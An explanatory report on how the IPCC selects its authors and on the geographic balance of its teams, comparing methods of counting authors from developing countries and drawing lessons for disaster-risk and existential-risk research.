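# Geographic representation in IPCC and disaster-risk assessment, and its lessons for existential-risk and AI research

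## How the IPCC, disaster-risk bodies and existential-risk research choose who writes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Every five to seven years, several hundred unpaid scientists write a new set of reports that governments use in climate negotiations and in their own policy. Scientists from North America and Western Europe wrote most of the first reports, published in 1990. The IPCC has tried ever since to bring in more authors from developing countries, where most of the world's people live.

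Disaster research has a similar imbalance, and so does the much younger field of existential-risk research. The IPCC has by far the most formal process for choosing authors.

### What an assessment is

A scientific assessment is a judgement on existing research. Its authors read the published work on a question, weigh conflicting studies, and state what the evidence supports and how sure they are. The IPCC uses fixed terms to express degrees of certainty, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent.

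An assessment can cover only what somebody has studied and written up. If few researchers have measured groundwater in a country, whoever writes the chapter on water has little to cite, wherever they come from. IPCC authors may also use grey literature, meaning reports and data from outside peer-reviewed journals, but they have to find it and justify including it.

Scientists on an IPCC chapter team can produce some of the research they assess. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, drew on interviews and long study of the IPCC to advise the designers of a similar panel on drug-resistant infections. They describe how IPCC authors who notice a gap in the literature team up and publish papers in time for the final report to cite them.

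The IPCC divides its subject among three working groups of authors. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. Each group produces its own report, and a shorter synthesis follows. The sixth round of reports (AR6) appeared between 2021 and 2023, and authors are now writing the seventh (AR7).

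Every report goes through the same stages. A meeting of experts drafts an outline, and governments approve it. Authors write a first draft and other experts comment on it. They then write a second draft, and both experts and governments comment on that. Finally, governments approve each line of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials and journalists read.

### The parts of the IPCC

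The IPCC is a panel of governments. They meet in plenary at least once a year to set the budget, decide which reports to commission and elect the scientists who lead the work. Each government also names a focal point, an office that handles its dealings with the IPCC, usually in an environment ministry, a climate department or the national weather service.

The IPCC decides by consensus, so a determined minority can delay decisions for a long time. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row at which governments failed to settle both the budget and the publication dates for AR7. On 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on dates until March. The United States had announced its withdrawal from the IPCC in January 2026. The IPCC replied that participation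 is voluntary and stays open to every UN member, with or without a formal announcement. It still counts 195 members.

The IPCC's scientific leadership is its Bureau, which has 34 members by the IPCC's count. Governments elect them for one assessment cycle, taking regional balance into account. Two co-chairs lead each Working Group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs and several vice-chairs form the Working Group's own, smaller Bureau, which chooses the authors.

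Each Working Group also has a technical support unit of some five to ten staff, who organise the author meetings, write guidance notes and enforce deadlines. The government of the developed-country co-chair usually pays for the unit and hosts it. Hughes and colleagues found that because nearly all the staff sat in the developed-country co-chair's institution, that side's scientific outlook and research networks tended to dominate the report. The units are somewhat less centralised for AR7, with Working Group I having a satellite office in China, Working Group II one in Singapore and Working Group III one in Malaysia.

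A unit that depends on one government is also exposed to that government's politics. In February 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the US space agency NASA ended the contract for the American unit that supports Working Group III. That October, the IPCC still listed the United States among twelve governments supporting the units, alongside China, Malaysia and Pakistan.

A secretariat of about fifteen people in Geneva corresponds with governments and runs the Trust Fund. The fund is made up of voluntary contributions and pays for, among other things, authors and delegates from developing countries to travel to meetings. The secretariat is not directly involved in writing the reports.

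An IPCC chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who run a team of lead authors. Review editors check that the team has dealt properly with the comments it receives. Lead authors can also ask other scientists to supply a passage, a figure or some data. These contributing authors need no nomination and have no responsibility for the chapter.

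### From nomination to appointment

Suppose a hydrologist at a university in Accra wanted to write for AR7. The IPCC (2025) called for nominations on 11 March, with a deadline of 17 April. She had to send a completed form and a CV in English of at most four pages to her country's focal point, rather than to the IPCC itself, and the focal point would decide whether to pass them on.

National focal points handle nominations differently. Britain's is part of a climate science team in the energy ministry. According to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC* (2025), it reviews each application and nominates everyone who meets the selection criteria. In other countries, the call for nominations may never reach universities. In an IPCC survey of nominations for its fourth report, only half of the focal points in developing countries had nominated anyone, compared with more than 90 per cent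 of those in developed countries.

If a scientist's focal point doesn't respond, a Bureau member can nominate them instead, as can an observer organisation, which is an international agency or non-profit group that the panel has admitted to its meetings. Some authors from developing countries have been nominated by the focal point of a developed country. Under the rules, the Bureau can also choose people whom nobody has nominated, if it knows them through their publications.

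Selection begins when each Bureau member marks first and second preferences among the nominees. According to the IPCC, the technical support unit then drafts a list from those preferences, taking account of expertise, region, gender and previous IPCC experience. The Bureau comments on the draft and approves the final version, and the secretariat sends the invitations. In August 2025, the IPCC announced that it had appointed 664 authors and review editors for AR7 from 3,771 nominees, a little over one in six.

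Accounts differ on how much say governments have at this point. Hughes and colleagues write that the lists are subject to government approval in plenary. Under the written procedure, however, governments only give general guidance and review, and the Bureau reports to them on how it made its choice. Governments have more control at the start, through the focal points.

If our hydrologist got her invitation, she took on several months of work on top of the meetings, according to a letter the IPCC (2025) sent to governments that August. The IPCC asked governments to pay for their own authors' travel where they could. It would try to use its Trust Fund to help authors from developing countries whose governments could not pay, but it warned that money was short, that the fund might support only a limited number of people, and that the help might not last.

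### The rule on geographical balance

Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), the group of authors "shall aim to reflect" a range of scientific views and expertise, geographical representation, a mixture of newcomers and people with IPCC experience, and gender balance. Only the item on geography specifies a number of authors, "at least one and normally two or more from developing countries".

The minimum is low, since a chapter team of fifteen would satisfy it with two members from developing countries. In AR7, 51 per cent of authors and editors come from developing countries or from economies in transition (chiefly the formerly communist states of Europe and Central Asia), so the minimum cannot explain the present numbers. It is also not a quota in the usual sense, because the procedure attaches no penalty to falling short, although the Bureau has to report to the panel on how far it achieved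 its aims.

The rules also don't specify whether an expert is "from" a developing country by citizenship, residence or employer, so a Kenyan-born professor at a Dutch university could count differently depending on the criterion.

The wording is more demanding for chapters about a particular region, where the IPCC "should make every effort" to engage experts from the region and should bring in outsiders when they have something essential to contribute. The IPCC (2024) argues that mixed teams keep an assessment from leaning towards the outlook of one group of countries and make authors less likely to overlook questions that matter in particular regions.

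### Disaster risk and existential risk

Disaster risk reduction is work to reduce the harm from floods, earthquakes, storms and other hazards. It includes emergency response, but much of it concerns exposure (how many people and buildings a hazard could hit) and vulnerability (how badly it would harm them). The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) leads the UN's work on the subject and supports governments in carrying out the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement that UN member states adopted in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015 and that runs until 2030. The framework's seven global targets include reducing deaths and economic losses.

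UNDRR also publishes assessments, the best known of which is the *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction*. UNDRR recruits the contributors itself, without national nominations like the IPCC's, and governments do not approve the text line by line.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for any event that could cause very large loss of life or welfare around the world. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, though the survivors could probably rebuild. Researchers in this field study threats such as nuclear war, engineered diseases, advanced artificial intelligence and asteroid impacts.

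Existential-risk research is a small field, consisting mostly of a few university centres and independent institutes, many of which depend on grants from foundations and wealthy donors. Nobody appoints its authors by country, and for the most part they are not appointed at all. A researcher picks a question, finds colleagues and money, and sends the paper to a journal. Employers and funders select who writes, usually one job or one grant at a time, and they do not have to account for the regional balance that results. A rule like the IPCC's would not work here because there is no appointment process to apply it to. Artificial intelligence is a partial exception, since governments have begun to commission assessments of it and the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts in February 2026.

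### Access and active participation

Appointing someone does not guarantee that the person will affect the text. In *Lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on inclusiveness across geographies*, Yamineva (2017) distinguished developing countries' access to the IPCC from their active participation in it. Access means having a place in the process, such as being listed as an author, attending a meeting or having the right to comment on a draft. Active participation means having a real influence on the result. Eight years later, at a discussion held by Hughes and colleagues for their study, Yamineva said that "inclusive access arrangements do not necessarily and automatically lead to inclusive participation".

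The IPCC Trust Fund pays for delegates from poor countries to attend the sessions at which governments approve a summary, but this access doesn't always give them a say in the final wording. The sessions often overrun, and delegates travelling on the fund's money have sometimes had to leave while others were still settling the text, though they would still appear on an attendance list.

The IPCC itself now accepts this distinction. *Inclusivity in the AR7*, its paper on the current cycle, treats inclusivity as covering both who sits on the author teams and whether others hear, read and consider their contributions. The second is much harder to check, because finding out who shaped a chapter means asking the people who wrote it or watching them work, whereas anyone with the author list can count countries.

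International bodies have spent more than thirty years trying to widen access and participation through rules, travel money, training and regional networks. What specific measures have they tried, which of them gave scientists from developing countries real influence on the results, and how many could a field with no focal points or Bureau adopt?

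## Arguments for representation and for expertise

When the IPCC's first report came up for acceptance in 1990, some developing countries objected. The panel's first chair, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, explained their resistance by saying that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. He asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" Hughes and colleagues quote the remark from a 1991 article by the climatologist Stephen Schneider.

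Western countries dominated climate science. According to INGSA (2023), an international network for scientific advice to governments, some developing countries feared that this would let the West dictate climate policy too. They were uneasy that the IPCC was both assessing the science and debating how to respond to climate change. In 1990 the UN gave a separate negotiating committee the job of drafting a climate treaty, and the IPCC went back to something closer to pure assessment.

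Bolin was making a claim about trust. A government might well trust a report more because its own scientists helped write it, even if the text would have been the same without them. Whether their participation also makes the report more accurate is a separate question.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) presents the best-known theory of why governments use some assessments and ignore others. According to this theory, scientific information affects decisions only if its intended users find it credible, relevant and legitimate.

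Information is credible to people who think it meets scientific and technical standards. It is relevant ("salient", in the group's term) if it bears on a choice they face, at the right time and scale. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will start as well as how much rain will fall. Information is legitimate if people think the process behind it was fair and took account of the interests and circumstances of everyone concerned.

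All three are judgements by users, so the same report can be credible in Washington and suspect in Harare. Few users can check a climate model, so most go by who took part, which organisation was in charge, and whether the process looked like science or bargaining. The author list therefore affects a report's credibility as well as its legitimacy, which may be why Bolin used "credibility" for what the Harvard group would mostly call legitimacy.

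Each quality must reach a minimum level, and having more of one does not make up for having too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s had little influence because the governments it was meant for weren't interested in the questions it answered. The early IPCC sought credibility through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries then complained about the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

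Raising one quality can lower another. An assessment limited to a small circle of leading specialists may gain credibility, but the scientists it leaves out have reason to call the process unfair, and officials lose the chance to say what they need to know. Including more people makes the assessment more legitimate, but some readers may conclude that its authors were chosen for political reasons. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, describe this tension as one between involving the "best" scientists and involving people whom decision-makers trust but who may have less expertise.

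A change in membership can also raise all three qualities together. Cash and colleagues give the example of adding developing-country scientists to an assessment that Northern scientists dominate. The new members may supply missing knowledge, ask more useful questions and give more countries a stake in the result. Cash and colleagues' summary table has arrows pointing both up and down for nearly every pair of qualities. The framework is useful for diagnosing a failure afterwards, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular appointment will help or hurt.

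One of their cases involves crop breeding at an international maize and wheat centre in Mexico. Conventional breeders had kept farmers out of the work, fearing that their results would lose scientific credibility without standardised trials. The resulting varieties often did not suit local fields or have the taste and storage qualities farmers wanted. The centre was trying out ways to combine breeders' and farmers' knowledge, but it was too early to say how well they worked.

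The evidence behind the framework is suggestive rather than strong. Cash and colleagues drew on a literature review, workshops and comparisons of cases in water management, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and fisheries. Clark and colleagues later studied a set of cases that included global assessments, and said they aimed to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses. They at first expected the content of reports to explain most of the variation in influence, but changed their minds after the first round of research.

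*Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than seventy interviews with policy-makers in the urban water sector and argues that these three qualities mostly reflect the concerns of scientists. It proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead, without listing legitimacy separately. This suggests that officials do not always care who wrote a report. However, the finding may apply less to international assessments, because city water managers seldom have to consider whether a report will help a rival government in treaty negotiations.

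### What diversity is supposed to do

Standring and Lidskog (2021), who studied how the IPCC selects its authors, distinguish two reasons for wanting diverse teams. The substantive reason is that diversity improves the report, because scientific knowledge depends partly on context, and people with different training and experience notice different problems and think of different solutions. The instrumental reason is that diversity makes people more willing to accept the report. One IPCC contributor they quote said that six white European men could write a perfectly good report on any aspect of climate change, but it would have a fraction of the impact.

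To improve a report, authors from developing countries have to draft text, challenge colleagues and bring in evidence. If the aim is only to have the report accepted, listing their names might be enough, at least until somebody asks what they contributed. An organisation that cares only about acceptance will tend to measure what is easy to count, and may stop checking whether the text has changed.

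*The IPCC's Lack of Geographically Diverse Expertise May Be Stymieing Climate Efforts* (Csanadi, 2023) suggests that the shortage of leading researchers from the Global South is one possible reason adaptation receives so little climate finance. African countries have contributed under 3 per cent of cumulative greenhouse gas emissions and urgently need to adapt to climate change, yet adaptation received only about a quarter of climate finance in 2019, with another tenth going to projects that mixed adaptation with emission cuts. The link is plausible but weak, because IPCC authors don't allocate the money, and lenders may prefer a solar farm to a sea wall because the solar farm earns revenue.

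Some of the people who run the IPCC's reports have another motive, training future experts. One told Standring and Lidskog that taking part may help people who don't start out with the strongest qualifications or publication record. This benefits those scientists and perhaps later reports, but it may make the current one somewhat worse.

### India and Brazil

Biermann (1999), in *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?*, used India as a case study to examine how far bodies such as the IPCC had influenced national policy. Biermann found that their influence was limited because global environmental problems ranked low on India's national agenda, the country had little independent research capacity on them, and few experts from the South took part in the assessments.

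More Indian authors would have addressed only the last of these. If officials had little interest in global environmental problems, a more balanced author list might have made no difference to them. Biermann therefore proposed a broad set of remedies, including more attention to the social and economic circumstances of developing countries, more research capacity in those countries, and assessments that continue and adapt, as the IPCC's do, rather than ending after a single report.

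Biermann's *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* (2000) also looked for bias in the global assessments themselves and found that many of their components favoured neither side. In some cases, though, assessments worked against the South or overlooked its interests by leaving out certain information, framing a problem in a way that suited one worldview, or choosing one method over another. Biermann thought even a few such cases mattered because they fed a general belief among Southern experts and officials that they could not take "international science" at face value.

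The Brazilian case fits Bolin's remark less well. *A Science-Policy Interface in the Global South* (Lahsen, 2009) draws on ethnographic research among Brazilian scientists, science administrators, activists and officials that began in 1999, with most of the interviews in 2002. It examines a dispute over whether the undisturbed Amazon forest is a carbon sink, meaning it absorbs more carbon than it releases. Much of the evidence came from the Large-Scale Biosphere-Atmosphere Experiment in Amazonia, a collaboration between Brazilian, American and European scientists with a budget of about $12–15 million a year. NASA and the European Union paid for a large part of the fieldwork.

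Brazilian scientists were central to this project, and they tended to favour the evidence for a large sink. Key officials who set Brazil's position in climate negotiations rejected their interpretation, although by Bolin's reasoning the scientists' involvement should have reassured their government. The officials suggested that foreign training and contacts had biased the scientists towards foreign interests. When the project's leaders held a meeting in Brasília in 2004 to discuss the research with policy-makers, fewer came than they had hoped, and most of those who came stayed only for their own panels.

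The two groups also wanted different policies. The scientists and much of the Brazilian press connected the sink with forest conservation. The officials worked in institutions that wanted to keep foreigners out of decisions about Amazonian land, and they opposed paying countries for avoiding deforestation. They also argued on environmental grounds that such payments would undermine the Kyoto Protocol's purpose of cutting emissions.

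Lahsen concludes that scientific participation is not enough to secure officials' trust. Bolin's claim that countries distrust assessments from which they are absent could still be true, even if taking part does not remove the distrust. He had mentioned policymakers as well as scientists, and the Brazilian officials had not joined in the research. But the case does undermine the assumption that Brazil's government will trust an author from Brazil. In an earlier paper, *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes*, Lahsen found that Brazilian scientists' perspectives sometimes reflected their international networks and sometimes reflected history and memories of colonialism.

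### The case for choosing by expertise

Assessing research for an IPCC chapter on ice sheets can require noticing that a model's alarming result depends on one assumption about friction at the base of the glacier. Somebody who has never worked with such models will probably miss this, however carefully they read. Outside reviewers may catch the mistake, but the authors have to understand the comment to act on it. A chapter team has perhaps fifteen people, so one weak appointment leaves a topic uncovered or doubles somebody else's work.

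Scientific findings are also supposed to hold regardless of who reports them, a principle the sociologist Robert Merton called universalism in 1942. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation at the same wavelengths in Lagos and in London. Swapping one competent team for another from a different continent adds nothing to the content if both would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If they would disagree, the evidence is probably too weak for either to express high confidence. Even some critics of the IPCC's narrow authorship accept part of this. Esteve Corbera, who studied the authorship of a Working Group III report, wrote that the analysis was not meant to challenge the validity of the report's messages.

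An organisation with a numerical target for authors from the South can meet it by appointing Southerners whose careers and contacts are in the North, a pattern that Corbera and colleagues found in Working Group III. This improves the figures but leaves the range of views much the same. Targets can also harm the people they are meant to help, since colleagues may assume that a well-qualified Kenyan scientist was appointed because of nationality.

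Having authors from the region does not protect a chapter from error either. In 2007, the IPCC's chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. The chapter's coordinating lead authors came from the Philippines, Japan, India and China. The chapter needed closer scrutiny from glaciologists of any nationality. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, after opponents of climate policy had begun using it to attack the whole report.

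On this view, author lists are uneven because research funding is unequal, and the solution is to fund universities, field stations and doctorates rather than adjust the lists. An IPCC vice-chair from Nepal, interviewed in Eco-Business' *IPCC vice-chair vows to give Himalayas attention they deserve*, agrees at least about the cause, saying that researchers have studied the Arctic more than the Himalayas and that regions with less published research have less representation in the reports. Csanadi replies that the experts already exist, citing a database of more than 170 Africa-based organisations that work on climate. Ninety of them work on forestry and agriculture, which gives the reply some support for chapters on food and land, but the database gives little indication of how many people on the continent could lead a chapter on cloud physics.

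The argument for expertise is weakest where it assumes that selectors can rank scientists neutrally. According to Hughes and colleagues, people on IPCC chapter teams recognise each other's authority largely through institutional affiliation and publication record, both of which favour scientists at rich universities. Expertise and balance also conflict less often than it might seem. The IPCC had more than five nominees for every place in AR7, so it probably had several capable candidates for many places and could consider region when choosing among them without lowering the standard. Expertise and balance do conflict in narrow specialisms where a few laboratories train nearly everyone.

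There is also some evidence that an author's country can affect the text. For *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) collected all 4,954 government comments on the draft Summary for Policymakers of Working Group III in AR6. They matched comments to the chapter teams responsible for the relevant passages, keeping 3,646 for analysis. Teams were more likely to accept a government's comment when more of their members worked in that government's country. They incorporated 31 per cent of comments on average, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and Germany and 43 per cent for Australia, all of which have many authors. Belgium and St Lucia also had high acceptance rates, despite having few or no authors.

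Crippa and Bayer think IPCC authors are responding to career incentives, such as the hope of government appointments or research money in their field, rather than to direct pressure. But in a survey experiment with 225 IPCC authors, they randomly varied which government had supposedly made a comment and found no favouritism. They suggest that authors favour their own governments only when they can share responsibility with a team and cite the underlying report as justification. A more innocent explanation is that a government and the scientists working in its country tend to know the same research and find the same points convincing.

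If the bias is real, it supports arguments on both sides. Countries without authors lose influence over the wording, which is a reason to include authors from those countries. But the bias is also a reason to worry about national ties in general, because including authors from more countries would spread the favouritism without removing it.

### Which claims depend on the author

Countries that use the IPCC's simplest method for estimating livestock methane multiply the number of animals by a standard emission factor, so if the factor is 30 per cent too high, the national total will be too. Down To Earth's *Unmasking the methane myth* argues that the standard values exaggerate emissions from Indian cattle because they do not account for what the animals eat and how that varies by region and season. An Indian author might be more likely to know about local measurements, but once those are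 available, a competent author from anywhere should reach the same answer about how much methane the cattle produce.

Sometimes people who aren't scientists have the evidence an assessment is missing. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, official assessments relied on catch rates from the offshore fleet, which pointed to a healthy stock. Inshore fishermen were seeing their catches fall, but as Cash and colleagues recount, the assessors had no comparable way to include their observations. The assessors needed a way to take in evidence from people outside their profession, and appointing scientists from more countries would not have provided one.

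National interests have more influence on views about a physical question when the evidence is thin. At the time of the Amazon dispute, scientists thought they knew roughly how much carbon the world's land was absorbing, but not where, so a bigger sink in one country implied a smaller total everywhere else. In 1998, a group of American scientists published a model that put most of the missing carbon in the northern hemisphere, and much of it in the United States. American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol seized on it. Brazilian scientists favoured a large sink in the Amazon, but the Brazilian officials in Lahsen's study held views closer to those of American scientists working on carbon in the Amazon. Nationality was therefore a poor guide to what people believed, and better measurements would reduce its influence further.

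Claims about impacts depend more on the author, because the author has to decide what to count. A drought assessment based on insured losses will largely miss farmers who have no insurance. A scientist who knows the area is more likely to ask about subsistence crops and to know which ministry keeps the unpublished records. This is the best substantive argument for regional authors, but it is an argument for knowledge of a place rather than citizenship. A Dutch hydrologist who has spent twenty years in Nepal may know the country better than a Nepali hydrologist who has spent that time abroad.

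No measurement can settle claims about fairness. In 1991, *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, by the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, attacked a US research institute's method for comparing countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Down To Earth recalls their distinction between "luxury" and "survival" emissions. That distinction disappears when everyone counts in tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a tonne from a family's rice field counts the same as a tonne from somebody's second car.

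Neither knowing atmospheric chemistry nor coming from India qualifies an author to say whether all emissions should count equally, and IPCC authors have no mandate to speak for their countries. But if nobody on the team questions the unit used to compare emissions, the report will present a moral choice as a technical convention. Authors from countries that the convention disadvantages are more likely to notice this choice and can make it explicit, so that governments can debate it openly.

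### Evidence that would separate the two views

If the substantive case for representation is right, chapters with more authors from a region should cite more research from it, including grey literature and work in languages other than English, and should sometimes reach different conclusions about impacts. Basic physical findings should change little. If only expertise matters, changing the authors' nationalities without changing the team's knowledge should not affect the conclusions. A fair comparison would have to account for the growth of research in developing countries, which could change both the author list and the citations.

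The worry about quality can be tested in a similar way. If appointing people for balance lowers quality, chapters staffed that way should contain more errors, or have more of the writing done by fewer people, than chapters on comparable subjects that were not. Searching more widely for qualified nominees should do less damage, if any, than filling a fixed number of places from a short list.

Testing the instrumental case requires evidence from governments. If the case is right, officials whose scientists took part should trust the report more, use it more in their own policy, or object to it less than similar officials whose scientists did not take part. Asking the scientists would not be enough, as the Brazilian case shows.

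If a study found that more diverse teams wrote much the same reports, the reason would still be unclear. The new authors might have had nothing different to contribute, or they might have raised objections in meetings that their colleagues ignored.

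## Author counts and what explains them

The share of IPCC authors working in the Global South rose from 11 per cent in the first report in 1990, which had about a hundred authors, to 38 per cent in AR6. Over the same period, the number of countries with at least one author rose from about 20 to 87. Tandon (2023) reports these figures in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, an analysis of all six completed assessments for the climate news site Carbon Brief. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) extended the count to AR7 and put the South's share at 42 per cent, a record for a full assessment.

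Both counts classify authors by the country of their institution. The South here means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Japan, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. The counts include coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors, but not the hundreds of contributing authors on each report.

Most of the decline in the North's share of authors came from North America. Almost 30 per cent of the first report's authors were from the United States, compared with around 10 per cent in AR6. Most other continents held or increased their share. Europe still has more than 200 of AR7's 664 authors, well ahead of any other continent.

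A few smaller IPCC reports have had a higher share of Southern authors than AR7, including the 2019 special report on land and the 2023 synthesis report. The special report on cities, due in 2027, comes close, with 39 of its 97 authors working at Southern institutions, according to Carbon Brief.

### Working Groups and roles

The IPCC publishes its own author counts, which group developing countries with economies in transition. The table below uses the IPCC's *Report on the selection of Coordinating Lead Authors, Lead Authors* (2018), which has a version for each Working Group, and its three progress reports from 2025: *Report by Working Group I*, *Report by Working Group II* and *Report by Working Group III*.

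| Share from developing countries and economies in transition | AR5 selected | AR6 nominated | AR6 selected | AR7 nominated | AR7 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I (physical science) | 23% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 46% |
| Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | 41% | 48% | 44% | 51% | 56% |
| Working Group III (cutting emissions) | 46% | 42% | 48% | 49% | 52% |

Working Group I has always had the lowest share. Climate modelling needs supercomputers and research groups with steady funding, which probably explains part of the gap. Those needs don't explain why the share nearly doubled between AR5 and AR6. The AR6 outline gave three chapters and an atlas to regional climate, which may have opened places for people who knew particular regions. The group's staff also prepared statistics on regional balance at each stage of author selection.

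Southern scientists held senior as well as junior places in Working Group II of the IPCC's *Fifth Assessment Report (AR5)*. According to the AR5 web page, authors from developing countries and economies in transition made up 44 per cent of coordinating lead authors, 41 per cent of lead authors and 38 per cent of review editors. The custom of pairing coordinating lead authors from developed and developing countries keeps the first figure up.

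However, the pairs came from a small set of countries. The record of a Bureau meeting (IPCC, 2010) lists the chapter teams first selected for Working Group III's part of AR5, with each member's country of residence. In ten of the twelve chapters from 5 to 16, at least one coordinating lead author lived in a developing country. That country was Brazil, India or China in nine of the ten chapters and Nigeria in the other. The chapter on regional development and cooperation had two coordinating lead authors, one living in France and one in Germany. Either the Bureau had dropped the pairing for that chapter or it was pairing authors by citizenship, which the list does not give.

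### Three percentages for one team

The IPCC has described the AR7 team as 51 per cent from developing countries and economies in transition. Tandon's figures for the same 664 people are 42 per cent by institution and 50 per cent by citizenship. All three are correct. They differ because they sort some individuals differently:

| How the count works | Authors counted as Southern or developing | A Kenyan citizen at a British university | A Ukrainian citizen at a Ukrainian university | A British citizen at a Saudi institute |
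|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of institution (Tandon) | 280 (42%) | No | No | Yes |
| Citizenship (Tandon) | about 332 (50%) | Yes | No | No |
| IPCC grouping | about 341 (51%) | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row assumes that the IPCC counts authors by citizenship. The IPCC does not state this for the whole team, but Working Group I describes its authors as coming from "62 citizenships", and the IPCC counts 111 countries in AR7, while Tandon, counting by institution, finds 90.

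Counting authors by citizenship instead of institution adds about 52 people to the Southern total. Because some Northern citizens work at Southern institutions, at least that many Southern citizens must work in the North, or about one in six of all the Southern citizens on the team. Tandon found that 28 of the 59 authors at British institutions are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Saudi institutions have 13 authors, but only five authors on the team are Saudi citizens.

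The gap between 50 and 51 per cent exists because the two counts group countries differently. For example, Tandon puts Ukraine in the North because it is in Europe, while the IPCC counts it as an economy in transition. The net difference is about nine people, though larger differences in both directions could be cancelling out.

The IPCC's records can link an author to two countries. Yamina Saheb, an energy policy analyst who wrote for Working Group III in AR6, was born in Algeria, has French and Algerian citizenship, and lives and works in Paris. The French focal point warned that competition among its applicants would be extremely tough, so Saheb arranged for the Algerian focal point to submit the application, with French support. The records list Saheb's citizenship as Algerian and country as France.

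Institutions are the right thing to count when studying the conditions authors work under, because an employer largely determines whether an author has journal subscriptions, paid time for IPCC work and colleagues who know the subject. Institutions also matter for national influence on the text, since the favouritism that Crippa and Bayer measured was towards the governments of countries where authors worked.

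Citizenship is closer to Bolin's concern, which was whether countries see their own scientists taking part. It is also useful in practice, because many governments use it to decide whose travel to pay for. The IPCC's grouping suits checks of a team against the panel's own rule on geographical balance. None of the three shows which places an author knows well.

Whether a Working Group has met its target can depend on whether its team is counted by citizenship or by country of residence. For AR5, Working Group II aimed to have at least 40 per cent of its team from developing countries and economies in transition. By citizenship, 127 of its 310 members (41 per cent) were from these countries. When the IPCC recounted by country of residence, to use the same measure for all three Working Groups, the figure was 115 of 309 (37 per cent).

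The counting method also affects the trend. Between AR6 and AR7, the developing-country share of authors rose seven points by the IPCC's count, from 44 to 51 per cent, but only about four points when counted by institution. Part of the recent gain therefore seems to come from Southern citizens who work in the North.

In AR7 alone, the choice of method changes the result by eight percentage points. In 2023 Tandon judged that the choice made little difference, because fewer than 60 of roughly 4,000 entries since 1990 listed one Northern and one Southern country. But that number was bound to be low because the older reports don't record citizenship.

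### The poorest countries

The IPCC reported that 44 per cent of AR6 authors came from developing countries and economies in transition, a category that includes both China and Chad. Only 14 per cent came from countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, where roughly half of the world's people live. Even allowing for differences in method between the two figures, well over half of the authors in the IPCC's category must have come from its richer countries.

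There is no published equivalent for AR7. The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026) report, from March, was the first in its series to include statistics on region and country group, but it only separates developed countries from those that are developing or in transition. The IPCC lists every author's country online, so anyone could match those countries to the World Bank's classification.

Africa's share of authors is a rough substitute for the share from low-income countries, since most of those countries are in Africa. By the IPCC's figures, Africa's share nearly doubled, from 8 per cent in AR5 to 15.7 per cent in AR7, or about 104 people. But the AR5 figure counts people living in Africa, while the AR7 figure apparently counts African citizens. Tandon found around 70 AR7 authors at African institutions, so by place of work the share rose from 8 per cent to about 11. Ten of them work at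 the University of Cape Town, in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country.

### Nominations and selections

A low share of Southern authors could mean that few Southern scientists were nominated or that the Bureau selected few of those who were. The Working Groups' figures for AR6 and AR7 are detailed enough to separate the two explanations.

Across the three groups combined, developing countries and economies in transition accounted for 43 per cent of nominations and 45 per cent of selections in AR6, and 49 and 51 per cent in AR7. Both shares rose by about six points, so nearly all of the improvement in selections matches a change in the pool of nominees. In both cycles, nominees from these countries were slightly more likely to be selected than the rest.

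The IPCC's figure of 3,771 AR7 nominees counts nominations rather than people. It is exactly the sum of the three Working Groups' nominations, and many experts were nominated for more than one group. In AR6, 189 of Working Group I's candidates were also candidates for Working Group II. An individual AR7 nominee's chance of appointment was therefore somewhat better than one in six.

In AR6, developing countries had a smaller share of Working Group II's selected team than of its nominations, 44 per cent against 48. In AR7 they had a larger share of the team, 56 per cent against 51. The IPCC noted that in AR6 the group had weighed balance "while acknowledging the funding limits for these authors", which suggests that limited travel money held the number down. The group mentioned funding limits again in AR7, but it had asked for extra trips from the Trust Fund so that it could include more people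 from developing countries.

The differences between regions are much larger. In AR7, Working Groups I and II together accepted 66 of 286 nominations from Africa, or 23 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those from Europe and 11 per cent of those from Asia. The pattern was similar in Working Group II for AR5, where Africa had 8 per cent of nominations and 12 per cent of places, while Asia had 20 per cent and 14 per cent.

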